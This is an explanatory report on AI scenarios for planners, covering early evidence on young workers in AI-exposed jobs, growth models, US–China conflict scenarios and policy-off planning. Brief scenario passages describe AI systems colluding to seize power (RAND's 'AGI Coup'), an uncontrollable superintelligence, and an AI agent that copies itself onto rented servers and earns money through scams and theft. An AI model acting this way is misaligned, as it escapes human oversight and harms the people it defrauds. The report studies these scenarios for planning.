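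Preference and law also play different roles in a scenario. A government can do little about whether its citizens want human priests, so that preference is an outside uncertainty, but rules that reserve work for people are a domestic policy choice. Korinek and Suh model the extreme case by adding to the baseline AGI scenario a planner who holds back automation from about year 14 to maximise wage growth. Wages then keep rising exponentially instead of collapsing. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all it could have produced.

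### What has happened in exposed jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

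Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and across all ages, employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay did not diverge the way employment did.

Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations where users more often handed over tasks had lost young workers, about 10% for each standard deviation increase in such use. In occupations where users more often worked with the AI, employment among workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is what one would expect if AI replaces beginners' textbook knowledge and complements the experience of senior workers.

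AI's share of the gap is much less certain. In a direct comparison, young people's employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the proportion of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrinks to 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They point out that controlling for education might remove part of AI's effect, since people acquire written-down knowledge through formal education and AI may act through that channel. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

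Government records show a similar pattern, with similar doubts about its cause. Tucker's working paper for the US Census Bureau, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), uses administrative data on employers and their staff, grouped by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired less. Employment for this age group stayed stable in less exposed industries. Earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed groups also slowed slightly. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment.

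In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Denmark had the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but that it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This suggests that AI was not the cause. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived, and did the same for workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out anything larger than 2%.

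AI had changed the Danish users' tasks more than their pay. Of these users, 85% had put the time they saved into other tasks, and in workplaces with an active AI policy about 17% had taken on entirely new ones, such as checking the AI's output. AI seems to complement these workers, although it has not yet raised average wages.

The Danish result is the best argument against blaming AI for the fall in young people's employment, but it has two limits. The records end in December 2024, before most of the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect that reaches both. If a company with a good chatbot takes customers from a call centre without one, the jobs disappear at the firm that never adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the same concern, and add that firms may cut hiring in anticipation of AI.

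More recent French data have a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

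Unemployment among recent American graduates has not risen significantly either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was not unusually high for summer in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates enter the job market. It also had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader measure showed no significant increase in 2026.

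This conflicts less with the payroll studies than it seems to. If a graduate can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead, the survey counts them as employed, while the payroll data show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was down by only about 2%. The graduate may still earn less and have a slower start, but this would not appear in either study as a change in unemployment or in base pay within an occupation.

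The labour market of 2026 belongs nearer the complementary end of the Government Office for Science's axis for labour displacement, except for entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI. The evidence on those jobs most likely reflects AI replacing workers, but the effect of education and the Danish comparison make other causes plausible.

Steady wages in 2026 do not show that AGI will complement workers. Wages rise at first in all three of Korinek's scenarios for the International Monetary Fund, so steady pay is evidence against only the fastest. If the aggressive scenario had begun in December 2023, wages would be collapsing about now, while the baseline scenario would still have most of its 20 years to run. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no decline linked to AI exposure in total American industry payrolls up to early 2026, but notes that such data would look the same whether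 AI was spreading slowly or having no effect. If it is spreading slowly, the effect should appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs. For planners, those hiring figures would therefore be a better early indicator than average wages, which in the baseline scenario rise for years before they collapse.

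## Economic growth: from a small gain to double-digit rates

Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth range from a gain of about a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth that would double the world economy in under three years. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared several of these estimates by calculating how far each departs from the trend, which they took to be the 2.07% average annual growth in world output per person from 1950 to 2024. The last column of the table shows how long output would take to double if each rate lasted.

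| Source of the estimate | What it expects | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend without AI | Growth continues as before | 2.07% | 34 years |
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | US GDP about 1.25% higher after ten years | 2.19% | 32 years |
| Goldman Sachs, investment bank | World GDP 7% higher after ten years | 2.74% | 26 years |
| Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario | Growth climbs to 18% over 20 years | 18% | 4 years |
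| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | Growth of 30% or more by the end of the decade | 30% | Under 3 years |

O'Neill and colleagues also include the view of AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay healthy until superintelligent AI kills everyone. Fast growth therefore doesn't prove that a scenario is going well.

According to O'Neill and colleagues, the estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. Those who give low figures consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, and assume that firms are slow to adopt them. Those who give high figures assume that AI will improve itself. The estimates also measure different things. Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs describe a one-off gain spread over a decade, after which growth could return to its old rate, while Aschenbrenner describes a new rate of growth.

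The British scenarios stay in the lower part of this range until 2030. In *Augmented Growth*, the Government Office for Science expects the economy to expand by up to a third over the 2030s, or up to about 2.9% a year. In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029, but growth by 2030 only matches that of the post-war boom, which was a few per cent a year in Britain. The office says growth could become unprecedented in the following decade. A department using only these scenarios would not test its plans against double-digit growth before 2030.

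### How AI becomes GDP in the Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues use one economic model for all their scenarios, so the results differ only because of assumptions about AI and about how easily workers change jobs. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. The model covers the United States up to 2030 and compares each scenario with a *no-AI path*, where GDP grows 2% a year.

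The model sorts workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, make up 62% of employment. AI can assist with or take over their tasks, but it does not affect the tasks of the other group, which includes builders, cooks and drivers. Five inputs describe AI, and two more describe how easily workers move from one group to the other. Korinek and colleagues assume these values for the start of 2030:

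| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker rather than assisting one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task that AI takes over | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
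| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of missing staff for whom growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI affected about 14% of tasks, judging by how people use Anthropic's Claude models, and people used it for about 10% of the work on those tasks. It therefore did about 1.4% of the economy's work.

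The first three inputs determine how much more the economy can produce with the same workers and machines:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × share of tasks affected × share of use × gain per use

The 0.6 is the labour share before AI. The gain per use enters as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 57% becomes ln(1.57) ≈ 0.45. In the substantial scenario, the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%.

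GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than productivity, because the capital stock also grows. As in Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises the return on capital, so investors build more of it. Here the capital stock rises to 14% above its no-AI path, which adds roughly five percentage points to GDP. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

Tasks are again complements, with an elasticity of 0.5. When legal advice becomes cheaper, the economy grows and needs more electricians. If AI cuts the labour in each contract review by 10%, reviews become cheaper, but clients order only about 5% more of them, so about half of the saved labour has to move to other work.

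Employers therefore want fewer cognitive workers and more workers of other kinds. Pay for cognitive work adjusts slowly, closing half of the gap to its market level each year, so firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay. Many of these people have to look for work outside their own group, where their search is much less effective. Unemployment rises because cognitive occupations lose workers faster than other occupations hire them.

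| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with the no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with the no-AI path | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with the no-AI path | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
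| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls from about 60% to 45% but the economy is 1.32 times as large. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower than without AI, and total pay in other occupations is higher by almost the same amount.

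The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, because the first three inputs multiply one another. Between mid-2026 and 2030, their product roughly triples in the modest scenario and grows 38-fold in the extreme one, and most of the increase comes late. A finance ministry that sees fairly ordinary growth throughout 2027 could still be in any of the three scenarios.

The 15% growth rate also could not be sustained in the same way, because most of it comes from AI spreading to more tasks and more uses. That spread has to stop once AI does all cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because the model leaves out robots, which could take over physical work after that.

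### Two assumptions about capital and pay

Korinek and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the supply of capital. They assume that a 1% rise in what owners can charge for the use of capital leads to 3% more of it. Under this assumption, GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% above its no-AI path and the average wage is 10% above its own. If the same rise leads to only 1% more capital, GDP is 21% above its path and the average wage is 9% below. If investors supply any amount of capital at today's return, GDP is 43% above its path and the average wage is 30% above. As in Korinek and Suh's model, automation can lower wages if capital grows too slowly to keep up.

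The second test varies how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, cognitive pay is 42% below its path and there is no extra unemployment among cognitive workers. If only a tenth of the gap closes each year, their pay ends up 3% above its path, but 24% of them are unemployed. GDP varies much less, from 29% to 37% above its path. Scenarios with similar growth could therefore involve either a collapse in professional pay or mass unemployment, and a ministry would need different policies for each.

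### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, but they compared them with public expectations by surveying 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and running the answers through the model. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a new kind of job.

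The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40% of what it could do, about half of that use to replace workers, and a displaced worker to search for a job for about eight months. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the 8.3% in the substantial scenario.

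The match is weaker evidence for that scenario than it seems. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and Korinek and colleagues took the remaining inputs, such as the number of new human tasks, from the substantial scenario itself. The typical respondent also expected more capable AI but less automation than that scenario assumes, and these differences partly cancel out. Opinions also varied widely, with 39% expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40% thinking it never would. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19% above the no-AI path.

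### When growth feeds on itself

Growth of 30% or more depends on AI speeding up research, especially research on AI. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model, but it adds very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas, their measure of technological knowledge, is only 0.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI.

One reason is that research receives a fixed share of GDP. If AI raises GDP by 5%, the research budget also rises by 5%, and ideas grow at most 5% faster, which would raise productivity growth from 1% a year to 1.05%. Ideas also become harder to find. With the values Korinek and colleagues take from past research, once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about seven times as much research (2^2.86 ≈ 7.3). But twice as many ideas make the economy, and therefore the research budget, only about twice as large, so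 the gains from research alone cannot fund enough new research to maintain that growth rate.

A more important reason is that new ideas in this model do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues fix the path of AI's abilities and use in advance, so any speed-up from AI improving itself must already be included in those assumptions. They consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

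*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips speed up work on software. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Korinek also co-wrote this paper, so the different results do not come from rival schools of economics.

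Growth accelerates without limit if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the example above, each doubling of the stock of ideas would have to raise effective research more than sevenfold. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. At a singularity, the equations give infinite output, so the model no longer describes a real economy. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent a singularity if machines take over the other tasks fast enough.

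The research group Epoch AI built part of this loop into its model, *GATE* (2025). In the model, society invests some of its output in chips, data centres and better AI software. The extra computing power lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. Several factors slow this growth, including the cost of expanding chip production quickly and tasks that hold back the rest of the economy until machines can do them.

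Epoch AI left out AI's effect on research in other fields, such as medicine or materials, and acknowledges that this may make *GATE*'s estimates too low. Including that effect would make growth explosive under many settings. The model searches for the investment plan that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, and it could not easily handle unlimited consumption. However, *GATE* also assumes that developers never run short of training data, which could make automation arrive too early.

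Growth could also be fast without new ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy with fully automated production, where machines can make more machines. If every hundred machines could replace those that wore out and build 18 more each year, output could grow by 18% a year without extra workers. The growth rate would be steady, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, whereas in Davidson and colleagues' explosive case it keeps rising.

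The models differ mainly in whether AI's progress depends on what AI has already achieved. In the Anthropic Institute's model, it does not. In *GATE*, it depends on investment, which AI increases by making the economy larger. In Davidson and colleagues' model, it also depends on research done by AI. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about this last feedback loop.

A scenario with explosive growth should therefore describe the loop that drives it. A scenario in which AGI arrives but growth stays modest should explain what weakens the loop, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take months no matter how clever the researcher is.

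### Growth with and without job losses

In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, faster growth always comes with more job losses. This is partly because of the inputs they chose. The scenario with the most capable AI also has the most automation and no new human tasks, but their equations allow other combinations.

If AI spreads as fast and raises productivity as much as in the extreme scenario, but only assists workers, and people can change occupation freely, the model's GDP in 2030 is about 21% above its no-AI path and the average wage is about 19% above. With the extreme scenario's 90% automation and the same freedom to change occupation, GDP is about 43% above its path, but the average wage is only about 6% above. Korinek and colleagues report a smaller GDP gain for the extreme scenario, 32%, because workers in their model change jobs slowly. So in this model, AI could deliver about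 half of the GDP gain without replacing anyone. The other half comes from machines taking over work and people moving to other jobs.

Workers can also lose heavily when growth is modest. Korinek and colleagues modelled a case with the substantial scenario's AI, scarce capital, and the extreme scenario's automation share, lack of new tasks and difficulty in changing occupation. GDP was 7.2% above its no-AI path, but total labour income was lower by the equivalent of 4.3% of GDP.

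The Government Office for Science goes further in *Transformation Economy*, where job losses cancel out almost all the growth that AI would otherwise bring. People who have lost their jobs or taken pay cuts spend less, and much of the profit leaves Britain because two American companies develop the AI systems that most people rely on. Even if the café owner never used AI herself, she would sell fewer lunches if the firms in the office block opposite replaced their staff with it.

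A hypothetical law firm shows how the growth could disappear. The firm has sales of £150 million, pays its staff £100 million and keeps £50 million as profit. It then replaces all its staff with an American AI service for £30 million a year. Because the service is imported, the firm's contribution to British GDP falls from £150 million to £120 million. If all the former staff found equally productive work, they would add £100 million, and GDP would be £70 million higher than before. But in *Transformation Economy*, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, many of them worse paid. If that half produced four-fifths as much as before, they would add £40 million, and GDP would rise by only £10 million.

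Spending could fall even though GDP has risen. The workers' income has dropped by £60 million, and the owners' profit has increased by £70 million. If the workers normally spend 90% of their pay, and the owners spend or invest half of their extra profit in Britain, total spending falls by £19 million. If the owners spend or invest 80% of it there, total spending rises by £2 million.

This second case resembles *Take-Off*, in which AI displaces even more workers but growth is rapid because wealthy owners buy more luxury goods and firms invest heavily. *Augmented Growth* also has a boom, but there it comes from most people keeping their jobs, earning higher wages and spending more in places such as restaurants. The British set therefore includes strong growth with both high and low job displacement, and weak growth with high displacement.

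Many economists would doubt that weak spending could hold growth back for long. Banks lend out the profits that owners save, and if few people want to borrow, interest rates fall until more firms invest. The Government Office for Science also expects displaced workers to find jobs eventually, though at much lower wages. However, the large job losses in *Transformation Economy* begin only in 2029, so the scenario describes the first year or two of the shock, when weak spending is most plausible.

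The Anthropic Institute's model assumes that the economy can sell whatever it produces. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot show layoffs reducing spending and causing further layoffs. This omission matters most for their forecast that wages outside cognitive occupations will be 34% above their no-AI path in the extreme scenario. Builders and cooks can earn that much only if customers can still afford their services. In *Transformation Economy*, by contrast, displaced office workers move into care, hospitality and construction for much lower pay than before.

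Total labour income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, which counts in the model's favour because workers as a group could go on spending about as much as they would have without AI. But in the model, people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new group, which is optimistic. In the past, displaced workers who found new jobs typically lost 10 to 20% of their pay.

The Government Office for Science does not explain why profits leaving Britain hold back growth in *Transformation Economy* but not in *Take-Off*, although American developers control the leading AI systems in both. A department that uses both scenarios would need to supply a reason, for example that British pension funds own a large share of the American companies and pay out some of the profits in Britain.

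## Geopolitical conflict and cooperation

Most of these growth estimates assume that firms can buy chips and that AI services can cross borders. A conflict between states could stop both. It could also make governments spend far more on AI than companies would alone, so a scenario has to specify what kind of conflict it contains.

### Five meanings of "conflict"

*Commercial rivalry* is competition between companies, often from the same country. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling technology abroad, especially AI chips and the machines that make them. In a *state-led race*, governments fund or direct AI development to gain an advantage over another state. *Cyberattacks* steal AI models or disable data centres. *Open war* includes blockades, invasions and missile strikes.

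Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous, barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The distinction matters to planners because an agreement between governments could end the race between the superpowers while the companies continued theirs.

| Form of conflict | What an observer could check | What an observer might miss |
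|---|---|---|
| Commercial rivalry | Release dates, prices and the time it takes competitors to match a new model | Models that companies keep for their own use |
| Export controls | Published rules, licences and chip shipments | Foreign companies renting chips they cannot import |
| State-led race | Budgets, state data centres, forced mergers of AI companies | Secret programmes |
| Cyberattack | Reported thefts, power failures at data centres | Attacks that the victim keeps quiet about |
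| Open war | Blockades, troop landings, strikes | How far AI caused the war or directs it |

In the Centre for Future Generations scenario *Arms Race*, published in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), much of the conflict stays hidden. In 2026, the US president starts a joint programme with the three leading American AI companies, known to only 200 people. China finds out quickly, but the public does not. Outsiders notice the Chinese programme first, from satellite images of building sites and from researchers who have gone silent on social media. The next year, China steals the weights of several American models. American officials discover the theft, say nothing, and tighten export controls a month later.

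The Centre for Future Generations' test for escalating rivalry depends on whether both governments have launched big AI projects. In this story, the test is met from 2026, but anyone relying on public information would have thought it unmet until 2027. The new export controls would have been one of the few visible signs of the theft.

### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND research report RR-A3034-2, July 2025) bases its scenarios on two axes, how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. The report defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, a stricter threshold than being able to do "most economically valuable work". The researchers tested draft scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and chose scenarios for the size of their effects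 rather than their likelihood.

| Effect on power | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The US gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: companies in the US, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the US and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips | *The New '90s*: American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, and foreign rivals trail by more than a year |
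| US adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: the US and China build roughly equal AGI, and the US loses its clear economic and military edge | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised rule, and China gains influence abroad while unemployment and unrest weaken the US |
| Both lose | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, spreads to companies, criminals and other groups, and overstretches governments | *The AGI Coup*: a few companies deploy AGI hastily, and the AI systems work together to take power |
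| AGI development stops | *The Corked Bottle*: an AI accident leads to a treaty, which the US and China both evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan |

The link between the two axes starts with the cost of building AGI. If it needs enormous data centres, only a few companies and states can build it, and controls on chips reduce their number further. If someone finds a much cheaper method, or a developer's model weights leak, many more can have it. A single leader can decide who gets access and on what terms. When several countries have AGI, the advantage goes to those that adopt it fastest and have the most useful allies. When almost anyone can have it, states lose power to everyone else.

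Influence also runs the other way, from AI's effect on security to how tightly the government controls its development. In *The New '90s*, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development rather than letting it spread. In *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*, defence keeps pace with attack, so the government can allow wide use. Pavel and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the axes are not fully independent.

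Some of the differences that the grid attributes to centralisation also seem to depend on cost. *Cold War 2* and *The Wild Frontier* are both in the decentralised column, but AGI is expensive in the first, so two superpowers have it, and cheap in the second, so thousands of groups do. A planner who knew only that development was decentralised could not tell which of these worlds to prepare for.

The other axis is an outcome rather than a cause, so the grid cannot show whether export controls would help the US. It is more useful for working backwards from an outcome, because Pavel and colleagues list the conditions each future requires. *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads* requires, among other things, that the US stays ahead in research and talent, that its allies help enforce chip controls, and that developers can keep AGI under control. It also requires that leading is worth more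 than following closely, which the researchers consider unproven. An agency could monitor these conditions and prepare for a different future if one of them failed.

Pavel and colleagues define the outcomes from an American point of view. They considered a fifth outcome, in which the US and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but gave it no scenarios because such gains often favour one side. This outcome may be the most important of the five for a planner in London or Delhi.

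### Who has AGI, and how many have it

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers four phases: both superpowers are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. The phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival.

CNAS argues that AGI does not automatically bring power, because a state has to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and do so more cheaply than it could by other means. It also doubts that the United States and China are running the same race. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. A scenario in which both governments race equally hard for AGI therefore depends on an assumption about China that could be wrong.

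In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, a central department of the Canadian government, held a workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on the workshop. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and whether there are many frontier developers, a few or only one. Three of them involve *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks.

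- ***AI Stall*:** AI in 2030 is barely more capable than in 2026, but its use spreads widely.
- ***Precarious Precipice*:** AI falls just short of AGI, and countries that adopt it slowly lose ground to those that adopt it fast.
- ***Hypercompetition*:** two or more companies or governments each control a superintelligence.
- ***Hyperpower*:** only one company or government does.
- ***Rogue ASI*:** nobody can control the superintelligence.

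Cass-Beggs and da Mota list global conflict and relations between the AI powers among the variables they mostly left out. War appears in their scenarios as an outcome instead. It is the main danger when rivals each control a superintelligence, while tyranny is the main danger when only one of them does. A planner could use the scenarios to compare these two dangers, but not to learn how a war over Taiwan would affect AI.

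They also skip the stage at which AI is roughly as capable as people, because they expect it to lead to superintelligence almost at once. If so, CNAS's four phases would pass too quickly for governments to do much during them. If AI stayed near the human level for ten years, the CNAS phases would be the more useful of the two.

### How a race could become a war

In both *Mushroom Cloud Computing* and *Arms Race*, China takes drastic action because its leaders expect to fall permanently behind. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when Japanese leaders under American sanctions preferred war to decline. In *Arms Race*, the Chinese president fears that superhuman AI could let the US intercept China's nuclear missiles or disable them before launch. He proposes a joint pause in military AI development in July 2028. The US refuses because neither side could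 verify it.

This route to war depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and they may be wrong. If CNAS is right that AGI might be hard to turn into power, a country could start a war to prevent a lead that would have given its rival little power. Pavel and colleagues think China's nuclear weapons and close trading ties could restrain both sides, though perhaps not if Chinese leaders saw AGI as decisive.

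In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would change American policy to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. They would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Both measures would be useful whoever got AGI first.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. The Canadian scenarios suggest a possible reason, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the risk of war to be highest before rival superintelligences reach a balance. A faster race might shorten that period. But it would leave less time for negotiation, and in *Arms Race* the speed of American progress frightens China into acting.

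Shared dangers could also push rivals towards cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft. The sum is small, but the shock leads to a summit and a hotline between the American and Chinese presidents.

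### Why conflict can speed AI up or slow it down

Geopolitical conflict can spur rivals to work harder and build better AI, or it can cause damage that halts AI development for all of them. *Arms Race* contains examples of both effects.

For the first two years, rivalry speeds up AI development. The American companies share their methods, and the government provides secure data centres. China pools its companies' computing power and tells its main chipmaker to prioritise AI chips over phone chips. Both governments push safety concerns aside. But the leading laboratories release few new models to the public, so AI can become more capable without becoming more useful to the economy.

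The Anthropic Institute's productivity formula can illustrate how secrecy in an AI race could limit the economic gains. In the institute's substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the work on those tasks, and productivity rises by about 3.2%. If a race raised the share of tasks affected to 40% but secrecy cut the share of work using AI to 20%, the gain would fall to about 2.2% (0.6 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.45), even though AI had become more capable.

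Open war slows progress more directly. In the ending *Hot War*, Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips that American AI depends on when Chinese troops land there in August 2028. Soon afterwards, explosions destroy facilities of the island's leading chipmaker. China then strikes several American data centres, and the US strikes data centres in China.

Losing chip factories would affect a country's computing power more slowly than losing data centres. Suppose a country's computing power would have doubled every year, but a war stops all deliveries of new chips. If the old chips keep working, after one year the country would have half the computing power it expected, and after two years a quarter. A strike that destroyed half its data centres would halve its computing power in a day. A government would have time to ration computing power between hospitals, the armed forces and AI developers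 if it lost its chip supply, but it would need to plan for a strike in advance.

Earlier stages of a conflict also affect who loses most from later ones. In *Arms Race*, export controls meant to protect the American lead have already cut China off from Taiwan's best chips. China therefore has less to lose from an invasion, and the loss of the factories would hurt the US more. The case for controls is that they might keep China too far behind to compete, as in RAND's *The New '90s*. A planner who includes strict controls in a scenario should consider both possibilities.

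In *Multipolar World*, Özcan and colleagues' other ending, the two sides avoid war but still lose the economic benefits. China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear war, and the two sides then agree to pause some military AI programmes under outside audit. The auditors struggle to distinguish ordinary commercial use from secret training of military AI, so governments impose sweeping restrictions on commercial AI, and markets crash. The truce therefore makes regulation much stricter than before, although the race had earlier weakened safety rules. The same restrictions would also slow the replacement of workers, so conflict has no fixed effect on either the regulation driver or the labour driver.

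Planners can avoid much confusion by stating separately, in each scenario, how hard governments are pushing AI development and whether chips and AI services still cross borders. The Government Office for Science combines the two in its score for global cooperation.

### Reading the axis in late 2026

A new American export control, which CNAS calls the Remote Access Rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It concerns remote access to advanced AI chips. A laboratory that cannot import these chips can sometimes use them by renting computing power in a data centre abroad.

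Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a major model every six months, and each one matches the best American model on release. The laboratory is then three months behind on average. If losing remote access to chips doubled the time between releases to a year, it would be six months behind on average, and almost a year behind just before each release. A laboratory whose models were already some months behind on release could then fall more than a year behind, and the Centre for Future Generations does not count an American lead of that size as narrow.

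The real effect could be smaller, since Chinese chipmakers may fill part of the gap. In the longer run, the rule could strengthen China's chip industry by giving it more customers and more state support.

Relations between the US and China were mixed in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, CNAS reports. Six months later, the US tightened export controls.

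Commercial rivalry and export controls are present in 2026, but the US and China are not at war. It is harder to judge how far a state-led race has begun, because governments could keep much of it secret. *Arms Race* suggests one sign outsiders could see. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies into a consortium, and they stop publishing their models' weights. Developers around the world would notice this within months.

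## Regulation and redistribution: the drivers that are policy choices

Regulation and redistribution are awkward drivers for a government to use, because it would be building its own future decisions into the scenarios meant to inform them. Britain, for example, can decide which tasks its hospitals hand over to AI and how to tax the profits, while whether China merges its AI companies is outside its control.

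### Leaving policy out or writing it in

The Government Office for Science writes policy-off scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. If a scenario already contains a retraining programme, officials cannot use it to find out what a retraining programme would achieve. A policy-off scenario works like the untreated group in a medical trial. One drawback is that the set looks gloomy, because the office left out everything the UK might do to improve matters and, in its 2023 set, deliberately included no future that was largely benign.

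A more serious objection is that it is implausible for a government to do nothing for years. The office concedes this in its first report, which says that nobody should imagine the UK government doing nothing before 2030. Such a scenario can still be useful. The café owner could write one in which the offices opposite stay empty for three years and she never changes her menu. She would not really wait that long, but the scenario would help her judge whether a new menu could save the business.

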